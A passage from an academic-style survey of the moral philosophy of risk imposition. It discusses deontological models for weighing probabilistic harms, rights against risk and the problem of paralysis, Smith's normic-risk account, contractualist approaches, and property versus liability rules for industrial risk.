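Huemer argues that the two-skier problem affects not only constraints against killing but every theory with lexical priority, meaning any theory on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. One example is Cardinal Newman's view that a single venial sin is worse than any amount of worldly suffering. Another is Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the music of Mozart.

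A donor with $20,000 shares Parfit's view, but only where the chance of a masterpiece is above 5%. She could help the poor or give $10,000 to each of two struggling artists, who would then each have a 4% chance of producing a masterpiece. Each gift to an artist is a mistake when considered alone, because the money would do more good among the poor. But the two gifts together have a 7.84% chance of producing at least one masterpiece, so she should make both. In the same way, two shots that are each permissible alone can be forbidden together.

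Huemer concludes that it is better to give up infinite weights. On the weighted model, if the certainty that an act would break a constraint counts against it with some finite weight, a probability p of breaking it counts with p times that weight. Let T be the number of people whose rescue would justify killing one innocent person for certain. An act with a probability p of killing one person must then be expected to save at least p × T lives to be justified. For most deontologists, T is well above five, because they deny that anyone may kill one person and use the organs to save five, an example that appears in the philosopher Seth Lazar's *Duty and Doubt*.

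Suppose that T is 100 and that an act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone. The act is permissible only if it is expected to save at least 0.1 lives (0.001 × 100), for example through a 10% chance of saving one person or a 1% chance of saving ten. If deaths were simply weighed against lives saved, 0.001 would be enough. The constraint therefore makes the required saving 100 times larger, however small the risk. The roulette player would need to save nearly 17 people and saves none. With ten lives at stake, shooting the skier is permissible as long as the chance that he is innocent is no more than 10%. Shooting two skiers is also permissible if each has a 4% chance of being innocent, because the two shots together require an expected saving of 8 lives and save 20.

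This resembles McCarthy's trade-off rule, with T specifying how far the good must outweigh the burden. Absolutists cannot use the model to weigh risks because their T is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinite, so the weighted model gives them zero tolerance for risk.

### A thousand repetitions

Suppose someone repeats the 1 in 1,000 act 1,000 times, endangering a different person each time. The expected number of deaths is 1, and if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Each act had to be expected to save at least 0.1 lives, so the whole series is expected to save at least 100, which is the number the rule requires for killing one person with certainty. The weighted model therefore gives the same answer whether one judges the acts singly or together.

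Under the cut-off model, the constraint against killing does not apply to an act with a 0.1% risk of killing someone, because that risk is far below the 5% cut-off. Someone could therefore perform each such act for an expected saving of only 0.002 lives. Over 1,000 of these acts, he would be expected to kill one person and save two. If he instead counts the series as one act, its total risk passes 5% at the 52nd repetition, though that repetition is no different from the 51 before it.

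If all 1,000 acts endanger the same person, his chance of dying is about 63%. Because he can die only once, the expected number of deaths is 0.63, compared with 1 when the risk is spread over 1,000 people. The weighted model therefore treats the series that endangers one person as less serious. Many deontologists would consider it more serious, because a man with a 63% chance of being killed has a far stronger complaint than anyone with a 0.1% chance.

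The weighted model faces a larger difficulty when people take risks for something other than saving lives. Most of us would allow a Sunday driver to expose Jones to a 1 in a million risk of death for a pleasant morning. But the model implies that if one pleasant morning justifies that risk, a million pleasant mornings would justify killing Jones for certain. Huemer can accept this, because he recommends a theory on which enough of any kind of good can outweigh any reason. A deontologist who thinks that no amount of enjoyment could justify a killing must either forbid the drive or stop multiplying the reason against killing by the probability of death.

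Despite these problems, the weighted model shows that the roulette can breach a constraint even if Thomson is correct about rights. The sleeper's claim not to be killed would count against pulling the trigger in proportion to the chance that the shot infringes it. On the weighted and zero-tolerance models, the constraint against killing bears on every act that might kill, however small the risk, whether or not anyone has a right against risk. On the cut-off model, it bears only on acts whose risk of killing exceeds the cut-off. This does not imply that the shooter wronged the sleeper when the chamber was empty. But a deontologist can reject the Risk Thesis without permitting people to impose small risks whenever the benefits slightly outweigh them.

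### Tenenbaum's case against multiplying

Tenenbaum thinks deontologists should not multiply values by their probabilities. Doing so makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of a value as possible, as an investor does with returns. But a deontologist who thinks lying is wrong because it is disrespectful isn't trying to minimise the total amount of disrespect in the world. It is also not clear that a 10% chance of lying is a tenth as disrespectful as a lie, or disrespectful at all, so the product may not measure anything.

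He agrees that probability matters. In one of his examples, a man can deliver food to a starving town in time only by driving a truck across farmland where children often play, and he would not see them from the cab. If driving across is wrong when the children are at school, it is also wrong in the holidays, when more of them are about. During the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps them away, the man should drive. But this shows only that raising the risk never makes an act easier to justify, not that the case against the act grows in exact proportion to the risk.

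Exact proportion also implies that at some point a minute change in risk makes a forbidden act permissible. Suppose you are defending yourself against an attacker, and a bystander is running towards the line of fire. You may not shoot, because that would seriously endanger her. Aiming a millimetre to one side would make you very slightly less likely to hit her, and Tenenbaum finds it hard to believe that this could ever make the shot permissible.

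His alternative is that moral rules govern kinds of act, and that risk changes which kind of act a person performs. Killing someone, seriously endangering someone, and imposing a trivial risk fall under different rules. A theory might forbid killing, allow serious endangerment only for the sake of a very significant good, and allow trivial risks for small goods. Which act a person performs also depends partly on what she knows. For example, someone who does not know whether her dinner guest is a vegetarian should ask, rather than estimate the probability and calculate an expected value.

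Tenenbaum doubts that "endangering" simply means "making harm probable". He says he is such a bad shot that a passenger in his car may be more likely to die than someone he fires a few rounds at from ten metres. Yet he would endanger the person he shot at, but not the passenger he drove home. That difference would explain why many people object to Russian roulette with one bullet in a million chambers but not to an equally risky Sunday drive.

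Repeated risks are harder for Tenenbaum to handle, because sorting acts into kinds brings back something like a cut-off. In one of his examples, a man takes his dog to work in a building where one unknown colleague is severely allergic to dogs. The dog could hurt her only if the two were stuck in a lift together, which is so unlikely that bringing it is permissible. The man then becomes the lift operator and spends all day going up and down with the dog. Each trip is as safe as before, but over the years an accident becomes likely.

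Tenenbaum accepts the conclusion that Jackson and Smith thought absurd, that each trip with the dog is permissible but the whole series is not. He defends this by comparing it with a cautious person's choices about cycling. She can sensibly cycle to one concert but refuse to cycle the same route to work every day for ten years, without changing her mind about how bad an accident would be. If the colleague fell ill during one rare trip, the man could call it a tragic coincidence, but not if he had brought the dog every day. When separate acts do not form a new kind of act, Tenenbaum judges them together. For example, firing six revolvers at someone, each with one bullet in six chambers, is no better than firing one revolver with four bullets in six chambers, since the risk is about two in three either way.

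This describes the lift operator's situation better than the weighted model does, since nobody thinks he goes wrong on one particular trip. It gives him less help in deciding what to do. On any given morning he can truthfully say that bringing the dog just this once is permissible. Tenenbaum answers that the operator may not ignore the series he is engaged in, which leaves open how many exceptions he may make. The vagueness may be accurate, but a deontologist cannot learn from the names of the acts whether a 1 in 1,000 risk of death counts as serious endangerment or as trivial.

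### Lazar and repeated choices

*In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) compares two ways of deciding when one may kill under uncertainty. Lazar thinks the first, a cut-off like the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, faces "insurmountable obstacles". The second fits deontological principles into decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty, and he thinks it much more promising. Tenenbaum, who had read an earlier version, takes Lazar's expected-value test to mean that an act that passes is permissible, but that one that fails may still be permissible on other grounds.

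In *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options* (2017), Lazar argues that a deontological decision theory must change the standard rule for choosing as well as the values that go into it. Most deontologists hold that people may favour their own interests, or sacrifice them, even when doing so is morally worse overall. The standard rule tells people to choose whatever has the highest expected value, which rules out such options.

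Tenenbaum gives an example of the difficulty. Many deontologists think you may give up your dinner to save one person, and may have your dinner instead of saving two, but may not save one when you could save two. (The example is easier to accept if you would have to give up something much more important than dinner, such as a leg.) No single ranking of the three choices fits all three judgments.

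*Anton's Game* (Lazar 2016) tests the arithmetic with repeated choices. Anton, a killer borrowed from Cormac McCarthy's novel *No Country for Old Men*, will kill his captives unless you toss a coin. If it lands heads, they live. If it lands tails, someone else dies and you face the choice again. Someone who keeps tossing until the coin lands heads causes an expected 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 death. Lazar sets the number of captives equal to T, so that you would be indifferent if tossing were certain to cause one death. With T at 100, tossing and refusing are exactly balanced on the weighted model.

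Suppose the first ten tosses are tails. Ten people are dead, but the prospects are the same as at the start, with 100 captives to save and one more death expected, so the model is as balanced about another toss as it was about the first. Yet someone whose T is 100 would never have agreed at the outset to kill ten people to save 100, since killing ten would have required saving 1,000. A lecture notice from the Uehiro Oxford Institute describes a similar problem, in which a trolley can run round a loop, killing whoever is on it, and return to the same junction, where a villain has tied down new victims.

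One response, which Lazar attributes to the philosophers Cécile Fabre and Darrel Moellendorf, sets a limit on acceptable deaths in advance. The limit here is one, so you would have to stop after the first tails and let the captives die. Lazar calls this "surely too severe". Jeff McMahan, who writes on the ethics of war, generally holds that only what lies ahead matters, not past losses, which would let you go on after any number of deaths.

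Considering only future outcomes seems right for the thousand separate acts. If the third act happens to kill someone, the people the fourth would help have done nothing to lose their chance of rescue, and the person it would endanger is in no more danger than before. Ignoring past deaths is much harder to accept in Anton's game, where every death contributes to saving the same 100 captives.

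## Proposals for which risks the right covers, 2015 to 2024

Weighing a possible death against the lives an act might save can show that playing Russian roulette on the sleeper is wrong, but it does not give him a complaint that his housemate lacks. A right against risk would give him one, but only if someone can say which risks the right covers. If it covers all of them, making toast infringes the neighbors' rights, because a toaster can start a fire.

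### The problem of paralysis

Almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. If everyone has a right against every risk, and nobody may ever infringe a right, then nobody may drive, cook or light a candle. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. In 2016, Sune Holm examined two solutions. One limits the right to risks above a threshold. The other keeps the right against every risk but denies that rights are absolute, so people may infringe the right as long as they compensate whoever holds it.

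Holm thinks both have serious practical problems. A threshold needs a principled level, and familiar rights have no threshold. A thief infringes the owner's right whether he takes a car or a hairpin. The sleeper loses nothing, so a threshold can't be defended by saying that people exposed to a tiny risk, unlike the hairpin's owner, usually lose nothing. That argument would also rule out a right against high risks.

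The second solution works only if compensating people is practical. If a driver had to find and pay everyone he passed, the effort would stop him from driving as effectively as a ban. McCarthy avoids this with his Natural Lottery Rule, under which the driver guarantees to pay anyone he injures and pays nobody else. Holm compares this to wanting to pay for a lottery ticket only if it wins. Holm concludes that McCarthy's proposal brings back the problem of paralysis, though some other account of compensation might not.

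The comparison is a little unfair to McCarthy, since a guarantee, like an insurance policy, has value before anything happens. But a guarantee is worth much less against a risk of death, which is the kind of risk people most want a right against.

*Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* argues against the popular view that anyone who permissibly infringes a right owes compensation. If the argument succeeds, the driver owes Jones nothing, and the Risk Thesis loses its most awkward consequence. But the thesis would also lose some of its support, because Thomson and McCarthy reasoned that since the woman who took her neighbour's drug ought to replace it, she had infringed his right. Without that duty, they would need other evidence that people can permissibly infringe rights.

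Holm concludes that the problem of paralysis seems to rule out a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

### A right against high risks only

Fei Song's *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions* (2019) defends a threshold view, the Sophisticated High-Risk Thesis, on which imposing a high risk of harm infringes a right but imposing a low risk does not. Three principles determine when someone may impose a high risk anyway. *High Risks, Rights and Permissibility* (Song 2017) gives an early version of them. A person may impose a high risk on others if they consent to it, if he does so to prevent a disaster, or if others may impose the same risk on him.

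These principles replace McCarthy's sliding scale, on which a large enough benefit of almost any kind can justify most risks. Song's right is harder to override. Nobody may expose a stranger to a high risk merely because many people would enjoy the result. This strictness makes it harder to justify an ambulance driver running a red light to save one patient, because it is not obvious that one death counts as a disaster.

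The reciprocity principle is meant to deal with activities such as driving. Steigleder objects to appeals to reciprocity because pedestrians and cyclists who never drive do not impose the same risks in return. Song's wording partly avoids this objection, because a pedestrian who never drives is still permitted to. But children are not permitted to drive, and neither is the epileptic whom Nozick worried about. The principle as worded would also make Russian roulette permissible in a town where everyone had permission to play it on everyone else. An acceptable version would have to exclude this.

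Song also complains that the Risk Thesis trivialises rights. Smith illustrates this with the toast example. People make toast because they like it slightly better than bread. If that slight preference justifies infringing their neighbours' rights, the infringements must matter even less than the preference does. McCarthy's argument that rights are not absolute does not resolve the difficulty, because one can agree that a dying woman may take her neighbour's drug and still deny that a taste for toast could justify infringing a right. Many philosophers think of rights as trumps, which at least some kinds of reason can never beat, and even Thomson, who resists that metaphor, allows that they may be "high cards".

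McCarthy has a partial answer. He suspects that people do not take risks seriously enough, particularly very small risks to very large numbers of people, and that accepting the Risk Thesis might correct this. That is plausible for a factory's emissions but less plausible for making toast, since people who make toast are not overlooking a reason against it.

Song also defends a threshold on rule-utilitarian grounds, which justify a rule by the good it does. If people have rights against high risks, they can form firmer expectations about how others will treat them and have better incentives to take care, which makes society better off. This helps answer Nozick's complaint that any line would be arbitrary, since a town has good reason to set a speed limit even though no particular limit marks a moral boundary. The defence is less good at explaining the sleeper's complaint, because he thinks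 the shooter owed it to him personally not to pull the trigger, and the usefulness of a general rule explains that only indirectly.

### One bullet among 100,000 revolvers

Smith adapts earlier cases by Nozick and Thomson into an objection to any probability threshold. Suppose that the right covers only risks of death above 1 in 500,000. A man puts one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers and mixes them up. He then picks one at random, spins its cylinder, aims at the sleeper's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of a shot is 1 in 600,000, so he infringes no right under the High-Risk Thesis. This chance is about a thirtieth of the risk that Jones bears from a year of Sunday drives past his house.

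Lowering the threshold does not help, because the man can always reduce the risk by adding revolvers. With 200,000 revolvers, the risk is lower than that of a single Sunday drive. With about 167 million, it is 1 in a billion, roughly Smith's estimate of the risk from a neighbour's toast.

Smith thinks this low-risk Russian roulette has the same marks of a rights infringement as the ordinary game, and he is inclined to think it might warrant even extreme force and severe punishment.

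The last judgement is the least secure. On the scale used earlier, where a bruise counts as 1 unit of harm and death as 10,000, the expected harm to the sleeper is a sixtieth of a bruise, and breaking the man's arm to prevent it looks excessive. Distrust of the set-up may also affect the reaction. In real life, nobody who saw a man aim a revolver at a sleeper would believe that it came from a pile of 100,000 guns, and people are right to treat every gun as loaded. But someone certain of the numbers would probably still object to the game much more than to toast, and that difference needs explaining.

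Nozick himself suggested that Russian roulette has no value for society and is not a normal part of life. Smith replies that making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster. Conversely, long custom would not excuse something like Russian roulette, just as it does not excuse the villagers in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*, who draw lots every year to decide which of them to stone to death.

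### Intending the risk

McCarthy explains the difference by the agent's intentions. On a familiar view, an intended bad outcome is harder to justify than a similar one that is merely foreseen. The Sunday driver knows that he is putting Jones at risk, but this is no part of his reason for driving, whereas the roulette player plays for the sake of the risk. Holm similarly attributes the difference to the player's reasons for acting, one of which is that the game endangers the sleeper.

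McCarthy also uses this idea against the High-Risk Thesis. He thinks the outcomes that are specially wrong to intend are probably those that infringe somebody's rights. If a 1 in a million risk infringes no right, then intending to impose it is not specially wrong, and defenders of the High-Risk Thesis cannot appeal to intention to condemn Russian roulette with a million chambers. On the Risk Thesis, both the driver and the player infringe Jones's right, but only the player intends to.

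Smith answers with two cases. In the first, a man wants toast but his toaster is broken, and someone offers to make him a slice if he plays low-risk roulette on the sleeper. He doesn't want to endanger anyone and may even regret having to do it, but he plays to get the toast. Smith thinks this is hardly better than playing for the thrill.

In the second case, which reverses the first, a man who does not want toast switches on his toaster only because doing so puts his neighbour at a tiny risk of death. He is malicious, but if the neighbour broke his fingers to stop him, most people would side with the man. So an intended risk can be nearly harmless, and Smith concludes that intention cannot account for the large difference between the toast and roulette cases.

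McCarthy could say that the man with the broken toaster does intend the risk, as a means to his toast. Smith replies that the risk must then also count as a means when someone makes toast in the ordinary way, since in both cases the person knowingly does something risky in order to eat. This reply seems mistaken. An ordinary toaster would serve its owner just as well if it could not catch fire, but the third party might want the game to be risky and refuse to hand over the slice if the guns were empty.

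A small change repairs the example. A man who likes the click of a revolver's hammer picks up a gun from the pile and happens to point it at the sleeper because he is facing that way. He would enjoy the click just as much if the gun were empty. It is still wrong for him to pull the trigger. Together with the case of the malicious toast-maker, this is strong evidence that the wrong doesn't depend on what the player intends.

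### Risk as a departure from what is normal

Smith's own proposal changes the idea of risk rather than that of a right. Everyone in the debate had assumed that the size of a risk is the probability of the harm. He points out that someone watching the game would not feel much better on learning how many revolvers there were. The bullet has to be in some chamber, and it would be no stranger for it to be in this one than in any other, so if the sleeper died, nobody would ask how it could have happened.

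The lottery numbers 10, 7, 13, 8, 25 and 19 are very unlikely to win, but if they did, no one would look for an explanation, because some set of numbers had to come up. But if a toaster caused a fatal fire, people would want to know whether the wiring was faulty, whether something flammable was nearby, and why no one put the fire out or raised the alarm.

Smith says an outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need special explanation by factors beyond the act itself. The less of this explanation a harm would need, the greater its "normic risk," as he calls it. An outcome can be rare and still normal, as when a particular set of lottery numbers wins.

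He makes the idea more exact by ranking possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might go. The most normal worlds have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act causes the harm, minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which someone performs the act. For roulette the result is 0 for any number of revolvers, because some of the most normal games end in a death. For toast it might be 7.

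Smith's Normic High-Risk Thesis gives each of us a right that others not act in ways that lower the abnormality of our being harmed below some threshold. If the threshold is 3, for instance, every version of the roulette infringes the sleeper's right, and making toast infringes nobody's. No probability threshold could separate the two cases this way, because with enough revolvers the roulette is less likely to cause harm than using any toaster.

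Smith keeps probability alongside normalcy as an idea of risk. He thinks people use both, which explains why three plausible claims about the game conflict: the risk halves whenever the number of revolvers doubles, roulette is always riskier than making toast, and making toast carries some risk. Starting from 1 in 6 and halving 28 times gives less than 1 in 1.6 billion, so on a single measure the game would eventually become less risky than making toast. Smith's solution is that the first claim is about probability and the second about normalcy. On his view, the man with 100,000 revolvers behaves less badly than the man with one, though both infringe the sleeper's right.

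It is less clear why people should have a right against normic risk in particular. Smith mostly leaves the question aside but offers one idea, which he calls speculative. If a man's toast burned down the house next door, he would not be fully responsible, because the fire would be due partly to things outside his awareness and control, such as a gas leak, whereas the roulette player would be fully responsible for killing the sleeper, however many guns he had started with. Normic risk might therefore depend on which harms we would be fully responsible for.

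The idea is attractive, but it seems to rely heavily on the agent's awareness of the danger. A man who knows that the wiring behind his toaster is bare is much more responsible if the house burns down than a man who doesn't know. Smith could say that a fire is a normal outcome of using *that* toaster. But the man would be pressing the same lever in the same kitchen if he didn't know about the wiring, so the size of the normic risk depends on how much of his knowledge the description of his act includes.

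### Chemicals in the river

Smith applies his account to McCarthy's case of a man who could dump his chemical in a pond, putting one neighbour at a larger risk, or in a river, putting a million people at a much smaller one. When risk is measured by probability, a large risk to a group can consist entirely of tiny risks to its members. Smith shows that this cannot happen with normic risk. If there is a high normic risk that someone in a group will be harmed, then there is a fairly normal world in which a particular person is harmed. That person is therefore at high normic risk, and if everyone in the group bears the same risk, so is everyone else.

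Smith writes this as ◊∃xHx → ∃x◊Hx, where ◊ stands for "there is a high risk that" and Hx for "x comes to harm". It is an instance of the Barcan formula. It fails for probability because the river makes a death among the million people about 63% likely, although none of them has more than a 1 in a million chance of dying.

The thesis's implications for the river depend on details that McCarthy left out. One natural way to fill them in is to assume that the amount of the chemical reaching each person varies, and that only the highest amounts do harm. An unlucky exposure would then need no more explanation than an unlucky spin of the cylinder. The polluter would infringe a million rights by using the river and one by using the pond, so using the river would be worse, as McCarthy thought.

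In Smith's next version of the case, the land by the river is private, trespassers face prosecution, and a high fence keeps people from the water. If someone were harmed now, one would have to explain how she got past the fence and why she tried. If this is abnormal enough, the polluter infringes no one's rights by using the river. It might then be better, other things being equal, to use the river than the pond, even if so many people live nearby that a death is still 63% likely.

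Smith accepts this. Anyone who climbed the fence would share responsibility for what happened to her, and he thinks only the Risk Thesis would make the river always worse. Raising the threshold to cover the fenced river would also bring more and more everyday activities under the right. He thinks readers who still insist that the river is always worse should look for the reason outside rights. Expected harm is the natural candidate, but he does not think it can settle the ethics of risk alone, since with enough revolvers it would make the roulette preferable to toast.

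This is the least convincing part of the proposal. It would be surprising if a given resident climbed the fence, but not if somebody in a large population did. A company that had worked out the 63% could hardly call the death abnormal. Smith's formula implies that if it would be abnormal for each resident to climb the fence, it would also be abnormal for somebody to do so, because somebody climbs it only if a particular person does. The need for explanation does not seem to work that way. "People do climb fences" is enough to explain why someone got in, but not why this careful, elderly man did.

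Smith mentions that one could accept a right against high probabilities of harm alongside the right against high normic risks. That would protect someone who faced a very probable harm that would still need special explanation if it occurred. It would not help the people behind the fence, since each faces a risk that is low on both measures.

### A rare failure that engineers understand

Equipment failure is a harder test than the toast example. Suppose a factory makes pressure valves for boilers, and long experience shows that one valve in 10 million has a hidden crack and will burst. The engineers know how the crack forms, but no inspection can find it. A baker fits one of the factory's valves to a boiler against his neighbour's bedroom wall.

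On one view, the normic risk to the neighbour is low. Valves normally hold, and if this one burst, investigators would look for a cause and find the crack, just as they would look for faulty wiring after a fire. On another view, the normic risk is as high as it can be. The baker took a valve from the crate much as the roulette player took a revolver from the pile. One valve in every 10 million has the crack, and it would be no stranger for the baker to have it than for anyone else.

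If the second view is right, the problem of paralysis returns, because the baker needs the same kind of justification as the shooter. So does anyone who uses a toaster, once somebody has counted how many toasters leave the factory faulty. It would also be perverse if studying a failure turned a low risk into a high one. If the first view is right, its defenders must explain why a loaded gun in a pile is part of the act while a cracked valve in a crate is an outside factor.

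Smith's best answer is probably that a loaded gun is working properly when it fires, whereas a valve that cracks is not. This keeps the baker innocent, but it makes normalcy depend on what people designed a thing to do. A firm that sold a cheap valve designed to fail once in 10 million uses would then impose a maximal normic risk, while a firm whose valves failed equally often by accident would impose hardly any. The account handles clear cases well, but for rare failures that people expect and understand, the result depends on how one chooses to describe them.

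### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualism does not divide risks by size or kind. On this theory, associated above all with the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Testing a principle means comparing the strongest complaint any one person has against it with the strongest complaint any one person would have against forbidding the act. Small complaints from many people do not add up to a large one. In *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, Rowe reports Rahul Kumar's contractualist account of wronging, on which one person wrongs another by failing to treat him as someone to whom he owes a justification. This is a good description of what the shooter did, regardless of where the bullet was.

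Contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint against a risk is. Johann Frick (2015) defended ex ante contractualism, which judges people's complaints by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Smith describes this view as discounting a person's complaint by how unlikely the harm is. Ex post contractualism judges complaints by how things turn out for each person, so one person's death counts in full even if nobody could have predicted who would die.

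Suppose a city can add a medicine to its water that spares each of a million people a week of severe migraine, a harm of 20 units. The medicine also gives each of them an independent 1 in a million chance of dying, an expected harm of 0.01 units. Ex ante, everyone has reason to want it, and nobody can reasonably object. Ex post, there is a 63% chance that at least one person will die, and that person's complaint of 10,000 units is far stronger than anyone's complaint about a migraine. Even discounted by the chance that anyone will have such a complaint, it is still about 6,300 units.

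The ex ante verdict seems right here. The ex post version also seems unable to permit driving or electricity, since over enough years both are certain to kill people whose complaints outweigh anyone's convenience. It therefore brings back the problem of paralysis at the level of general principles. A defender could answer that giving up electricity would also kill some people, but that reply justifies only activities with very large benefits and does little to justify driving for pleasure.

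The ex ante version does badly when the people exposed to a risk are not the ones who benefit from it. If a polluter saves money worth 5 units to him by using the river, and each person downstream has an expected harm of 0.01 units, his complaint against a prohibition is 500 times stronger than any one of theirs. The ex ante version therefore permits the pollution whether a million people live by the river or a billion. It also permits a man to start an infected car to go and buy running shoes, though he will almost certainly kill someone he cannot identify. An ex post contractualist condemns both men, because someone will very probably die for a trivial gain.

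Critics of the ex ante view also object that it gives too much weight to ignorance. Suppose a blood test could identify anyone whom the medicine in the water would kill, and the city could not supply her separately. If the test identified someone, her complaint would be at full strength and the city would have to do without the medicine. Before the test, the city could go ahead. Every resident, including the one whose life the test would save, would therefore have a reason beforehand to vote against it. The ex ante contractualist can reply that this is no paradox, since each voter rightly prefers near-certain relief to a tiny chance of being saved. But the city could then avoid wronging anyone by deliberately not finding out whom the medicine would kill.

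Smith, who refers to Joe Horton's criticism of the ex ante view, adds that the view cannot distinguish low-risk roulette from making toast, because it measures risk by probability. A contractualist can say more in reply than Smith allows, because contractualism tests principles rather than single acts. A principle forbidding every act as risky as making toast would rule out cooking, heating and most of daily life, while a principle against pointing possibly loaded guns at people would burden almost nobody. The reply is weaker if the game is the great joy of an enthusiast's life. The sleeper's expected harm is a sixtieth of a bruise, so on the ex ante view the enthusiast has the stronger complaint.

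Oberdiek's version of contractualism begins with the question of why imposing a risk needs any justification at all, which *The Moral Significance of Risking* answers by appeal to autonomy. His principles then permit a risk only if the agent could justify it, under its gravest reasonable description, to each person who bears it. This test does not rule out the player's act in the case of the 100,000 revolvers, since his evidence supports no graver description than a 1 in 600,000 risk. To condemn him, Oberdiek would have to rely on his other idea, that the player takes the sleeper's life into his own hands.

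Oberdiek recognises a right only against impermissible risks, so he needs no risk threshold and does not have to say that making toast infringes anyone's rights. McCarthy would object, as he does to all such rights, that this one cannot help us work out what is permissible. Oberdiek can reply that his principles determine what is permissible, and that the right determines who may complain when someone breaks those principles.

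### Risks that the agent can control

Steigleder proposes that everyone has a right that others not expose them to a risk of serious harm without sufficient reason, and also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. He therefore distinguishes two classes of risk. A risk is an F-risk, or risk to freedom, if prohibiting it in general would be unfair to agents. It is a W-risk, or risk to well-being, if permitting it in general would be unfair to potential victims, so anyone who imposes a W-risk needs a sufficient reason, such as the victim's consent.

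Some F-risks are minor. A woman with a bad cold need not isolate herself, though she should keep her distance from others and avoid people for whom the cold would be dangerous. Other F-risks involve damage that the person taking the risk could make good. Someone may drink coffee while reading a borrowed book if they could afford to replace it, but not if it is a first edition with a dedication to the owner's grandfather.

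The more important F-risks are risks of death to individuals, where the agent can control the risk by taking proper precautions. Steigleder thinks these include using a gas stove whose supply line someone checks and driving carefully, though he admits that the driving example is controversial. A careful driver imposes a W-risk as soon as he stops paying attention.

This explains low-risk roulette well without relying on what the player wants. However many revolvers there are, he cannot control whether the one he picks will fire. He could check by opening the cylinder, but that would defeat the purpose of the game. The polluter cannot control what happens downstream either, so he needs a sufficient reason, and saving money is not one. Steigleder also counts a risk that looks controllable as a W-risk if it could kill a great many people at once.

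The baker, however, cannot control the risk from the valve, since no precaution will reveal the crack. Steigleder asks only that an agent be sufficiently certain that the harm will not occur, so if a 1 in 10 million chance of harm meets that standard, the baker imposes an F-risk. But then a roulette player with enough revolvers could claim the same certainty. Steigleder can answer that the player has taken no precautions and only started with many empty guns. That distinction is fair, but it means that two people may impose equal risks on the same neighbour and only one of them needs a special reason.

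The table shows what the main proposals imply about four cases. The last column covers the unfenced river, where the polluter acts only to save money and each of a million people has a 1 in a million chance of dying.

| Proposal | Toast | Ordinary roulette | Low-risk roulette | Small risk to a million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Thesis | Infringes the neighbours' rights slightly, but permissible | Violates the sleeper's right | Infringes the right; a violation only if the player's intention or some other factor counts against him | Infringes a million rights; a violation if the small burdens add up |
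| High-Risk Thesis, by probability | Infringes no right | Violates the sleeper's right | Infringes no right once there are enough revolvers | Infringes no right if 1 in a million is below the threshold |
| High-Risk Thesis, by normalcy | Infringes no right | Violates the sleeper's right | Violates the sleeper's right, however many revolvers there are | Infringes a million rights if an unlucky exposure would need no special explanation |
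| Ex ante contractualism | Permissible | Wrongs the sleeper | Permissible if the player's complaint against a ban is stronger than the sleeper's against the tiny risk | Permissible if the polluter saves more than any one person's expected harm |
| F-risks and W-risks | Permissible, as a controllable risk | Violates the sleeper's right | Violates the sleeper's right, because the player cannot control the outcome | Violates a million rights, because saving money is not a sufficient reason |

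## What the right would cost industry

The accounts of the right disagree most about activities that expose very many people to a very small risk, as much of industry does. Suppose a solvent plant imposes a 1 in a million risk of death each year on each of a million neighbours. The expected number of deaths is one, as in McCarthy's river case, but the plant repeats the exposure every year. If the risks are independent, the plant will almost certainly kill someone within 40 years.

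Suppose a plant's million neighbours each have a right against every risk, and nobody may infringe it without their consent. A single refusal would then close the plant. Even if only one person in 100,000 would refuse every offer, the company should expect ten refusals, and its chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000.

Suppose instead that the company may go ahead if it pays for the exposure. Economists price small risks by the value of a statistical life, the total a large group would pay for a safety improvement expected to prevent one death among them. At an illustrative value of $10 million, a 1 in a million risk of death is priced at $10. The company would owe each neighbour $10 a year, or $10 million a year altogether.

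If people have a right only against yearly risks of at least 1 in 100,000, as a threshold theory might hold, the company owes nothing. It could make the plant nine times as dangerous, killing nine people in an average year, without infringing anyone's right. As with the Sunday drives, the result changes if one adds up the exposures, because a neighbour's total risk reaches 1 in 100,000 after ten years.

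Under McCarthy's trade-off rule, the plant must do enough good to outweigh one expected death a year. If that means doing twice as much good as harm, its products must be worth $20 million a year more than they cost to make, and if it means a hundred times as much, they must be worth $1 billion more. A plant that makes chemicals for purifying drinking water might pass both tests, while one that makes solvent for nail varnish might pass only the first. A company that passed would still owe compensation.

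### A veto or a price

Whether the plant closes or pays $10 million depends more on how the right protects people than on which risks it covers. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) distinguished three ways the law can protect what belongs to a person. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it from her at a price she accepts, so she has a veto. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it without her agreement if they pay a value that a court or another public body sets. Under a rule of inalienability, she may not sell it at all.

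The same thing can have all three kinds of protection. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement to acquire her house, but the government may take it for a road and pay the market value, and a contract to sell it may be void if she signs while drunk.

Calabresi and Melamed show why a veto can block a change that everyone would welcome. In their example, a town of 100,000 people wants to turn a tract of land into a park, and each resident would pay $100 for it, or $10 million in total. The land has 1,000 owners, who each value their plot at $8,000, or $8 million in total. A sale would create a gain of $2 million to share, but each owner knows that the town needs her plot and may hold out for more of the gain. If enough owners ask for well over $10,000, the town gives up. Residents also have a reason to hide how much they want the park, since each hopes that the others will pay.

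The solvent company would have the same trouble with a thousand times as many sellers. Suppose the plant is worth $50 million a year to its owners and customers, and each of a million neighbours would be willing to accept $10. The deal would leave a gain of $40 million. But if the neighbours guessed the size of the gain and each asked for $60, they would be asking for $60 million in total, more than the plant is worth, and nobody would get anything. The last neighbour to sign could ask for millions on her own.

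Calabresi and Melamed think the law cannot practically give people a veto over accidental injuries. Everyone who might injure someone would have to negotiate beforehand for the right to do so, which would be "extremely expensive, often prohibitively so". They conclude that this is why the law generally puts a price on accidental injuries instead.

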